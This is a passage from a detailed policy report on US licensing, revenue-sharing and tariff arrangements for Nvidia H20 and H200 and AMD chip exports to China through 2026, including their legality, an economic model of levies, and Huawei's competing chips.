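| Nvidia's possible H20 sales in one quarter, as of August 2025 | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million |
| Nvidia's actual H20 sales under the August licenses, to January 2026 | $60 million | $9 million |
| AMD's MI308 sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 | $390 million | $59 million |
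| AMD's forecast for the first quarter of 2026 | $100 million | $15 million |

The government's 15 percent share would have been almost $2.8 billion a year if Nvidia's sales had returned to their early 2025 level of $4.6 billion a quarter and stayed there. On the two companies' actual sales up to January 2026, it would have been about $68 million.

American licensing had little to do with the shortfall, since some Nvidia customers had licenses and still did not buy. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from ordering the H20. Most people in the American debate that summer had assumed that China would take whatever the United States allowed. Supporters of the sales therefore overestimated how much influence the H20 would bring, and opponents overestimated how much computing power it would add, at least in the short run.

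It remains unclear whether the government received even the $68 million. AMD discusses the 15 percent in its 2026 reports without mentioning any payment, and Nvidia mentions none in its account of its H20 sales. Either company could still have paid. The share due on AMD's fourth-quarter sales would be little more than 1 percent of the $4.6 billion that AMD reported as its cost of sales for the next quarter, so a payment could easily be included in a larger figure without being visible. But there is no public evidence that either company paid, and without a regulation it is hard to see what would have obliged them to.

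## The H200: licenses with conditions and a 25 percent tariff, from December 2025

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. He announced on social media that the company could ship it "under conditions that allow for continued strong national security," and that 25 percent of the sales would be "paid to" the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

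The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP is therefore also 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's 2,368. Its memory transfers 4.8 terabytes per second, only a fifth more than the H20's. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the H200 takes about 14.6 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, compared with 17.5 for the H20. A Chinese buyer who moves from the H20 to the H200 therefore gains mostly in training.

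The announcement became policy in January 2026, when a BIS rule set the conditions for licenses and a presidential proclamation imposed the 25 percent charge as a tariff. Both had published terms, unlike the 15 percent levy on the H20.

### The performance limits

The H200 still falls under 3A090, so every sale to China needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has officials review applications case by case for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS counts the bandwidth to all of a chip's memory, inside or outside the package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving memory onto the circuit board.

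The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The TPP of AMD's chip, and of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 for comparison, follows from the manufacturers' 8-bit speeds without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second:

- MI325X: 2,614.9 × 8 ≈ 20,919
- B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 | |
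| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The H200 is about 25 percent below the TPP limit. AMD's MI325X is less than half a percent below it, and BIS seems to have set the limit just above that chip. The B200 exceeds the TPP limit by about 70 percent and the bandwidth limit by almost a quarter, and some versions are faster still.

BIS wrote that the new policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Applicants must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. These conditions make it much harder for Nvidia to cut a Blackwell chip down to fit the performance limits, as it did with earlier chips to make the A800 and the H20. Half a B200 would fit, with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second.

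### Volume and supply

BIS also capped the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. Because the cap compares shipments of the same chip, it allows at most one chip for China and Macau for every two in the United States, and none if the chip is made only for China.

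If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could export 500,000 to China. Their combined TPP would be about 7.9 billion, ten times the basic limit that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as Malaysia through 2027. The H200 had been on the market for more than a year by January 2026, so Nvidia started with an allowance from past sales. The allowance grows more slowly as American customers move to newer chips.

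The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could easily meet these conditions with H200s it already had in stock. They are harder to meet with new production, because TSMC also makes Nvidia's newer chips.

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) reports that Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) quotes him as saying in August, of the company's expected growth, that "the unconstrained growth would be a lot higher," which suggests Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. Nvidia could still have complied with the rule if the shortage was in something the H200 does not use, such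 as TSMC's newest processes, but BIS would need detailed production data to tell. The rule relies on the exporter's certification and supporting data, which BIS may check by any method it chooses.

### Testing and customer checks

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must select and test a sample of the chips. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity against the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

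Testing would detect a chip that is more powerful than stated in its paperwork, a risk CSIS had raised, but it cannot show who will use the chip. For that, the rule relies on declarations about the buyer.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also confirm that nobody on the Entity List will take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. It must describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers, and list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, including companies with a parent in any of those places.

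Cloud companies also may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with any user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open model trained on its licensed H200s, because anyone could then download the weights. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, runs a large cloud business and has published many open models.

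All of this depends on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. A military laboratory could rent computing power through a front company, and BIS has had trouble inspecting license holders in China. According to Mayer Brown, the 2026 spending bill that both chambers of Congress had passed by mid-January would set aside at least $10 million for BIS to enforce the restrictions on who may use 3A090 chips and for what.

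The rule also favors data centers inside China over Chinese-owned ones elsewhere. An application to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but one to send them to the same company's data center in Germany still faces a presumption of denial.

### The tariff

President Trump signed the proclamation on January 14, 2026, and it took effect the next day. It rests on Section 232, a provision of trade law that lets the president restrict imports for reasons of national security. It puts a tariff of 25 percent on two narrow groups of chips and on products that contain them:

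| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

The ranges are so narrow that they apply almost only to the two products. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second is too low for the tariff to apply. On these figures, an exporter could seek case-by-case review for H100s and owe no tariff.

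The proclamation exempts from the tariff chips for American data centers, research, repairs, startups and public agencies, and for consumer and industrial uses outside data centers. It defines a data center as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, so the owner of a smaller one would have to qualify under another exemption. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips that enter the United States on their way to customers abroad. This includes chips bound for countries other than China, but a customer in Japan can avoid the tariff by having its chips shipped directly from Asia.

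H200s bound for China must pass through the United States, because case-by-case review covers only exports from the country and a laboratory must test the chips there. The importer pays customs a 25 percent tariff on the chips' value, has the laboratory test a sample, and then ships the chips to China. On a chip valued at $20,000, the tariff is $5,000.

The tariff has nearly the same effect as the 25 percent share that Trump had announced, although an import tariff may still amount to an unlawful tax on exports. It is a much more reliable way to collect money than the H20 arrangement, because customs officers collect it before the chips leave for China. The H20 arrangement depended on companies paying a 15 percent share that no regulation required.

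### Licenses, shipments and sales

In late February 2026, Nvidia reported its first license, which covered a small number of H200s (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China*). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had no revenue from the licensed chips yet and did not know whether China would let them in (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*). Three weeks later, Huang said Nvidia had licenses for "many customers in China." The US government eventually approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

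Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet on July 14 he told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The main obstacle was now the Chinese government's restrictions on imports rather than American approval.

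That summer ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

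Nvidia's quarterly results show how little it sold at first:

| Quarter ending | Revenue forecast | Actual revenue | Licensed sales of H200-generation products to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | none |
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | less than $0.9 billion |
| October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| January 2027 | $130.0 billion | | no shipments planned |

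The July figure is an upper limit, because Nvidia disclosed only that the H200s made up less than 1 percent of $89 billion in data-center revenue. The $2.4 billion in the following quarter was 40 times what the company had earned from the H20 under its August 2025 licenses, but about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue that quarter.

On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. Kress also said there were no current plans for further shipments. That statement is better evidence than the company's forecast for the next quarter, published in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which assumes no data-center computing revenue from China. Nvidia had made the same assumption in August, for the quarter in which it then sold $2.4 billion.

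She gave no reason, but several are plausible. Huang had resigned the week before while facing allegations of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, according to AsiaOne. The day before the announcement, BIS had issued its rule on computing power rented abroad. Nvidia's board had also just set up a committee on export controls and national security. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the new chair, Harvey Jones, on "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market. Chinese restrictions had also made the business less valuable. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

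That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at the H20's price of about $12,000, 600,000 chips would have cost $7.2 billion, while Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If all ten approved buyers had done so, they would have had 100,000 chips, and $2.4 billion would come to a believable $24,000 per chip. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

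The same uncertainty affects the tariff. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would be about $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, and it would be at most about $820 million on both quarters' sales. The government's 15 percent share of Nvidia's H20 sales would have been $9 million. If 600,000 H200s did pass through American customs, the tariff would have been at least $1.8 billion, even at the H20's price.

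### For and against the sales

Huang made the same case for the H200 as he had for the H20. He said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argued that Chinese companies were doing well because Nvidia had been forced to give up the market, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. The argument is stronger for the H200 than for the H20, because a company that wants to train large models has a reason to choose the H200 over a Chinese chip and keep writing its software for CUDA.

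BIS presented the conditions as a way to keep China's computing power from exceeding American capabilities or supply. Supporters can also point out that by the autumn of 2026 Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems, two generations newer than the H200. Chinese developers seem to have had access to better chips already. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. If so, the H200 would not have given them a new capability, and BIS would at least have known who bought the licensed chips.

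Opponents worry about how many chips China could buy as well as how powerful the chips are. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing in January 2026 that private Chinese companies buy chips for uses that "ultimately assist militaries of our foreign adversaries." Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, called the policy a mistake and asked Congress to reverse it. Most of the experts and members of Congress at the hearing were skeptical of the sales, according to Mayer Brown.

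The licensed quantities partly support their argument. At the training efficiency assumed earlier for the H100, 100,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, reaching the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. If all ten buyers had received 100,000 chips each, China's total AI computing power would have grown by about half from its estimated level at the end of 2025. Older chips still add to computing power, and Chinese companies' demand for it was growing.

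The disagreement depends partly on whether Beijing would let Chinese companies rely on the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News. The record so far supports him. A company that gets 10,000 H200s while its government discourages further purchases still has good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, so the sales cannot have created much dependence. Beijing's restrictions have also meant that the sales added far less to China's computing power than opponents feared. That could change quickly if the stockpile in Hong Kong is as large as reported, since Beijing could admit those chips even if Nvidia never ships another.

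### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would require companies to offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. BIS's January rule takes a similar approach by requiring certification that exports would not delay American orders. BIS can change its own rule quickly, but an administration would need Congress to drop a requirement set by statute. The bill was pending when Mayer Brown reviewed it in January 2026.

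Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. As introduced, the bill would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing the export of any chip under 3A090, or its equivalent, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Macau. This is modeled on how Congress already reviews arms sales. "Should Congress have oversight when selling missiles to other countries?" Mast asked at the hearing. "Yes, the same should be said for chips."

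The act is now much closer to passing. It is the main one of the three export-control bills cleared in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Its ban on Blackwell-class sales to China would not by itself affect the H200, which is from the generation before Blackwell. But if the notice requirement survives in the final text, members of Congress would have 30 days to object before BIS could issue another H200 license.

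## Charging for export permission: the law and the economics

There is no clear precedent for the US government taking a fixed share of a company's foreign sales in return for permitting those sales. The government has sometimes forbidden exports, but it has often encouraged them, and past tax programs rewarded companies for selling abroad (Fortune, 2025). The 15 percent share of H20 sales and the 25 percent tariff on the H200 may both be unlawful, and neither does much to limit how many chips China buys.

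### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." It came out of a dispute at the 1787 Constitutional Convention, where southern delegates feared that the North would use Congress to tax their exports, while others, such as Alexander Hamilton of New York, wanted the government to have the revenue. The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so no statute can authorize a tax on exports.

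In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the clause forbids even a general tax on goods in export transit. IBM shipped American-made products to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured the shipments with foreign companies, and the government taxed the premiums. The Court rejected the government's argument that the tax was acceptable because it did not single out exports.

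Ordinary taxes that apply before goods begin their journey abroad are lawful. In 1904 the Court upheld a tax on cheese made under an export contract, because cheese for the home market bore the same tax. But even at that stage, the clause prohibits duties that the government imposes on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation."

The government may also charge exporters for services. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a harbor maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value. The government called it a user fee, but the Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much the exporter uses the harbor. The Court contrasted the charge with a 25-cent stamp for packages of export tobacco, which it had upheld in 1876. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price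 did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco.

### The ban on license fees

The statute behind the export controls also provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an export license application (50 U.S.C. 4815(c), U.S. Code, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision interpreting this provision.

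The executive branch also may not raise general revenue by itself. The Constitution gives that power to Congress, and an agency may collect more than the cost of a service only if a statute clearly allows it.

### The 15 percent share

The H20 arrangement is the harder of the two levies to defend under the fee ban, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay for licenses and the amount depended on the sales that the licenses allowed. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who now works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, considers both levies illegal. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), she cites Trump's account of the bargain, in which he would grant the licenses if Huang agreed to "pay us as a country something."

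The government's best reply is that it never formally charged anything. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. But if the payment was voluntary, the government had no right to it. Nvidia told investors that it might be able to export without paying if the policy never became law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit*.

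The government could also read the fee ban narrowly, as covering only charges for handling paperwork and not a share of later sales, but the ban's phrase "in connection with" makes that reading difficult.

The Export Clause is less clear. The share was a percentage of revenue and paid for no service, so it cannot count as a user fee under the harbor case. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has written about the clause, told Fortune that he could not see what the share was other than a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, likewise wrote that it "surely qualifies" as a forbidden tax.

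But TSMC made the H20 in Taiwan, and the chips could go to China without entering the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this weakens the constitutional case because such chips are not "exported from any State." Dong notes that the Supreme Court has never directly decided the point. Even if the Export Clause doesn't cover these chips, the share was probably unlawful, because the fee ban and Congress's power over taxes apply wherever the chips ship from.

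### The 25 percent tariff

The tariff is easier to defend because it is based on a statute, Section 232, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that this power includes charging fees on imports. In February 2026 it struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, but said that Section 232, by contrast, does authorize duties.

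This tariff, however, hardly adjusts imports. According to the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the danger is American dependence on foreign chips, since the country fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. Yet the tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country, and those bound for China enter the United States only for the tests that BIS requires. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs," the reverse of what the statute allows.

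The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Covington (2026) reports that Trump announced the 25 percent payment on December 8, 2025. The commerce secretary did not send him the report that provides the legal basis for the tariff until December 22.

The government can reply that a company could avoid the tariff by making its export chips in America, which is the result the proclamation calls for. That argument is weak for the H200, since few companies would build a new production line for a chip two generations old. The government can also describe the tariff as the first step in a larger plan, because the proclamation foresees broader chip tariffs after trade talks. Courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232.

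The dispute under the fee ban is over the words "in connection with." The license rule and the proclamation are separate documents under separate laws, and the rule does not mention the tariff. But they took effect on the same day, and Nvidia told investors that its H200s would owe the tariff because of the inspection its license requires. The government answers that the tariff and the license rule do not cover exactly the same chips. The tariff could apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and it would not apply to chips made there and sold to China.

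By routing the H200s through the United States, the government gained a legal basis for a tariff. But it also gave up its best defense of the 15 percent share against an Export Clause challenge, because these chips do leave from American soil.

The government can argue that it is taxing an import, which the Constitution allows. It might add that the Export Clause protects American goods, not Taiwanese goods passing through the country. But the Supreme Court has said that it looks at "things rather than names," and this charge falls almost entirely on chips that the importer intends to export. The proclamation also bars drawback, the refund of import duties on goods that are later exported. With that refund, the tariff would have cost exporters to China almost nothing.

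The outcome is hard to predict. A court could strike down the tariff under Section 232 or the fee ban without ruling on the constitutional question.

### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could repair. Nvidia and AMD would qualify because they bear the cost, but they have had little reason to sue, since the government could stop granting licenses if they won. U.S. Shoe risked less when it sued for a refund of the harbor charge, because it needed no special permission to export shoes and some 4,000 similar claims were pending.

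Dong argues that many others could sue. If the government would not have issued the licenses without the payments, anyone hurt by the licensed sales can attribute that harm to the payments. She includes Chinese chipmakers that compete with Nvidia, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers, and buyers whose orders arrive late.

One gap in the argument is that a court could cancel the charge but leave the licenses in force, which would not help these plaintiffs because they object to the sales. Trump's remarks support Dong on the H20, but for the H200, BIS has published its own reasons for allowing sales, none of which depends on the tariff. Nvidia has also stopped shipping, which makes a continuing injury harder to show.

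States that tax Nvidia's profits avoid this problem because the charge reduces the profits they can tax. Their losses would be small. A state that taxed 5 percent of Nvidia's income at a 9 percent rate would lose about $2.7 million a year from a $600 million tariff.

A court might also refuse to hear the case, because the export control statute rules out the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency's decisions. Dong argues that courts can still act when an agency breaks a clear and mandatory prohibition, and that they can always hear constitutional claims.

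Nobody appears to have sued to strike down either levy. In the closest case, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation. They asked only for company records about the payments, according to Montgomery's *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (2026). An Intel shareholder sued for money over a related deal, the sale of a 10 percent stake in the company to the government, and named the commerce secretary as a defendant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US* (2026).

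Broader tariffs have met far more resistance. Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026) describes a challenge to new duties on goods from 60 trading partners, after courts had thrown out two earlier versions. Those tariffs fell on many payers who had nothing to lose by objecting, while the chip levies fall on a few companies that need the government's permission to sell.

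Congress could settle part of the matter. In November 2025 two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would forbid making the benefit of an export license depend on any payment and require the return, within 30 days, of money already collected. Congress could instead repeal the existing ban on license fees, but it could not authorize a tax that violates the Export Clause.

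### What a levy does to price and sales

Suppose a company makes a chip for c dollars, sells q of them at price p, and pays the government a share t of its revenue. Its profit is:

(1 − t) × p × q − c × q = (1 − t) × [p − c/(1 − t)] × q

The right-hand side is (1 − t) times the profit of a company that pays no levy but has a unit cost of c/(1 − t). Multiplying by (1 − t) shrinks that profit by the same proportion at every price, so it does not change the most profitable price. The company therefore sets its price as if its unit cost had risen from c to c/(1 − t), which is an increase of a third when the levy is 25 percent.

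Take an invented chip that costs $8,000 to make. The keenest buyer would pay $40,000, and each $1,000 off that price brings in 10,000 more sales. With straight-line demand like this, the most profitable price is halfway between the unit cost and the highest price anyone would pay:

- Without the levy: (40,000 + 8,000) ÷ 2 = $24,000
- With the levy, the effective unit cost is 8,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $10,667, so the price is (40,000 + 10,667) ÷ 2 ≈ $25,333

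Sales fall from 160,000 chips to about 146,700, or roughly 8 percent.

In this example, the levy comes to $6,333 per chip. Buyers pay $1,333 of it through the higher price, and the American seller absorbs the other $5,000, almost four fifths of the total. Dong expects that Chinese companies would accept the extra cost, but she notes Nvidia's warning that it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the 15 percent. The government collects about $930 million from the levy but loses about $200 million in corporate tax at the standard 21 percent rate, because the seller's taxable profit falls by about $950 million.

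Sales fall so little because the seller's margin is high. Even after paying a quarter of the original $24,000 price, it would keep $18,000 on a chip that cost $8,000, so it still wants nearly all of its customers. A seller with higher costs reacts much more strongly to the same 25 percent levy:

| Unit cost | Price without levy | Price with levy | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $22,000 | $22,667 | −4% |
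| $8,000 | $24,000 | $25,333 | −8% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $33,333 | −33% |
| $30,000 | $35,000 | no sales | −100% |

Nvidia is near the top of this table. It reported a gross margin of 75 percent for the quarter ending in July 2026, compared with 67 percent in the example. The 75 percent figure covers the whole company, and Nvidia's margin on H200s for China may differ.

The result also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If a 1 percent price increase cut sales by the same percentage at any price, the same chip at the same starting price would go up to $32,000 and sales would fall by about 35 percent. Straight-line demand is probably more realistic for China, where buyers can turn to Huawei's chips, smuggled Nvidia chips or rented computing power, so demand should disappear as the price climbs. But the 8 percent figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

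### Domestic substitutes and limited supply

If Huawei's chips improved and nobody would pay more than $28,000 for the invented chip, Nvidia's most profitable price would fall to $18,000 without the levy and $19,333 with it. The levy would then cut sales by 13 percent, up from 8 percent before Huawei's chips improved. Some of the lost customers would buy from Huawei, so China's computing power would shrink by less than Nvidia's sales would. If Huawei offered an equally good chip at a fixed price and could make enough of them, Nvidia could not raise its price at all. It would pay the whole levy and sell as many chips as it would without one, as long as it still made a profit on each.

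When chips are scarce, the levy's effect depends on whether the seller has another market for them. If the seller has only 100,000 chips and can sell them only in China, it sells them all for $30,000 each, with or without the levy. If it could sell the same chips elsewhere for $24,000 each, free of levy, the cost of sending one to China is the $24,000 forgone, not the $8,000 spent making it. The levy then raises the most profitable price in China from $32,000 to $36,000 and halves sales there.

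Dong and CSIS disagree about which case applies to the H200. Dong writes that the chip shares TSMC production processes with Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, so more H200s for China could mean fewer of the newer chips for American customers. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that H200 exports do not compete meaningfully with the Vera Rubin systems because their supply chains are separate. If CSIS is right, the tariff probably had little effect on how many H200s Nvidia wanted to sell to China.

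The sales figures cannot settle the question, because Beijing restricted imports. If a government admits only a certain number of chips, buyers will take that number whether each chip costs $24,000 or $25,333.

### A ban, a quota or a levy

The same invented market shows how a levy compares with other restrictions. A quota of 100,000 chips would raise the price to $30,000. A levy of 60 percent would produce the same price and the same sales, but most of the profit would go to the government and not the seller. The two policies come apart when demand changes. Suppose the highest price anyone would pay rises to $60,000 because Chinese AI companies need more computing power:

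| Policy | Chips sold, highest price $40,000 | Chips sold, highest price $60,000 | Levy collected in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 160,000 | 260,000 | none |
| 25 percent levy | 147,000 | 247,000 | $0.9 billion |
| 60 percent levy | 100,000 | 200,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Quota of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | none |

A quota lets officials set how many chips can be sold to China but not their price, while a levy lets them set only the charge. A levy is therefore a poor choice if the danger rises steeply once China has enough chips for some purpose, such as training the most advanced models. It makes more sense if each additional chip does about the same amount of harm.

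A ban is the safest option if even a few chips are dangerous, but it gives up all the revenue from sales and any dependence on US chips that sales would create. It also leaves the most unmet demand for smugglers to supply, while a quota leaves less and a 25 percent levy leaves very little.

A levy also applies to all buyers alike. It drives away the customers who value the chips least, perhaps a university or an online retailer, while a weapons laboratory with a state budget would probably still pay. A license officer can refuse the laboratory and approve the retailer, if their applications are honest.

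The H200 policy combines these tools. BIS limits exports of each chip to half of its American sales and reviews every buyer, and most of the reduction in risk comes from these conditions. The tariff mainly determines who gets the money. The government could in theory auction a fixed number of licenses, which would both cap exports and raise revenue. But an auction would plainly be charging for licenses, so it would probably violate the fee ban.

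### Could the charge equal the harm?

Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity, such as polluting, by the amount of damage it does to others. A seller then goes ahead only when the sale is worth more than the damage. For chips, the government would estimate how much each one adds to the danger from China's armed forces and charge that amount.

No one can estimate the harm with any confidence. If a million H200s raised the expected cost of future conflicts by $10 billion, the right charge would be $10,000 per chip, well above the levy in the example. If they raised it by $100 billion, the right charge would be $100,000 per chip, which is more than any buyer would pay and so would amount to a ban. People who accept the dependence argument would put the harm near zero or think that the sales improve American security, in which case there should be no charge. A levy of about $6,300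 is correct only for someone who estimates the harm per chip at about that amount.

Charging a percentage of the price is also an odd way to account for a chip's danger. The 15 percent share on a $12,000 H20 works out to about 76 cents per unit of TPP, and the tariff on a $24,000 H200 to about 38 cents. The charge on the stronger chip is therefore a higher percentage of its price but only half as much per unit of TPP. If the concern is that China will train more capable models, a charge based on TPP would fit it better.

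A government can also start a pollution tax low and raise it as evidence comes in. But if it underestimates a chip's military value, it cannot recover the chips already sold, and the levy revenue would not compensate an ally harmed as a result.

### The arguments about precedent

Some critics object more to the practice of charging for export licenses than to the amount charged. Rep. Kamlager-Dove warns of licenses going "to the highest bidder," according to her office. A government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve more sales. The head of BIS pressed his staff to clear H200 sales faster, but that does not show that revenue was his motive.

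The money alone is a weak incentive, because $600 million in tariff revenue is less than 0.01 percent of annual federal spending and does not go to BIS. The political incentive may be stronger, because officials who have announced a profitable deal want it to produce results.

Krishnamoorthi told Export Compliance Daily that by putting a price on security, the United States signals to China and American allies that its principles are "negotiable for the right fee." The allies' reaction matters because the controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose toolmakers give up Chinese sales at American request. Now that Nvidia sells H200s to China, either government could ask why its companies should keep giving up sales there, whether or not the United States charges for permission. The charge adds to the problem mainly by making the earlier refusal look like a bargaining position.

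The worry about other exporters is better supported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) thought the H20 deal reflected a belief that companies should pay their own government a share of their overseas sales, and Reason (2025) expected it to lead to more such deals, as the treasury secretary had hinted. Within four months Trump had raised the rate to 25 percent and said the same approach would apply to Intel as well as AMD.

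The new legal form, an import tariff, limits how far the practice can spread. The government can collect the tariff on a Taiwanese chip by routing it through an American laboratory. It could not do the same to an airliner built in Washington State, because the airliner is never imported. A charge on American-made exports would have to be an open export tax or another informal understanding, and courts could strike down an open tax much more easily than an informal understanding.

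Defenders of the levies can fairly argue that a license to sell in a restricted market is worth a great deal, and that taxpayers should share in the profit it makes possible. The example supports them in that a charge that barely changes sales raises money with little waste. But such a charge also does little for security, because sales barely change.

The argument that the levy provides leverage is weaker. Washington can influence Chinese buyers by refusing licenses, and it could do that without charging anything. The levy gives it more influence over Nvidia, which pays most of the cost.

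The argument for dependence even counts against the levy. If keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software makes the United States safer, the government should want the chips to be cheap, but every dollar the levy adds to the price makes Huawei's chips more attractive.

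## China's response: domestic chips, discouraged purchases and countermeasures

Chinese companies can replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's only if Huawei's chips are good enough and Huawei can make enough of them. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, holds two large processor dies in one package. SemiAnalysis put its speed at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, which is four fifths of the H100's and about a third of the B200's.

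In September 2025 Huawei announced its chip plans through 2028. It said its next chip, the Ascend 950, would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of 8,000, well below the 910C's. But the 950DT, a version planned for the end of 2026, would read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, as fast as the H20 and faster than the H100. On those figures the 950DT, like the H20, would be better suited to running models than to training them.

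### How many chips Huawei makes

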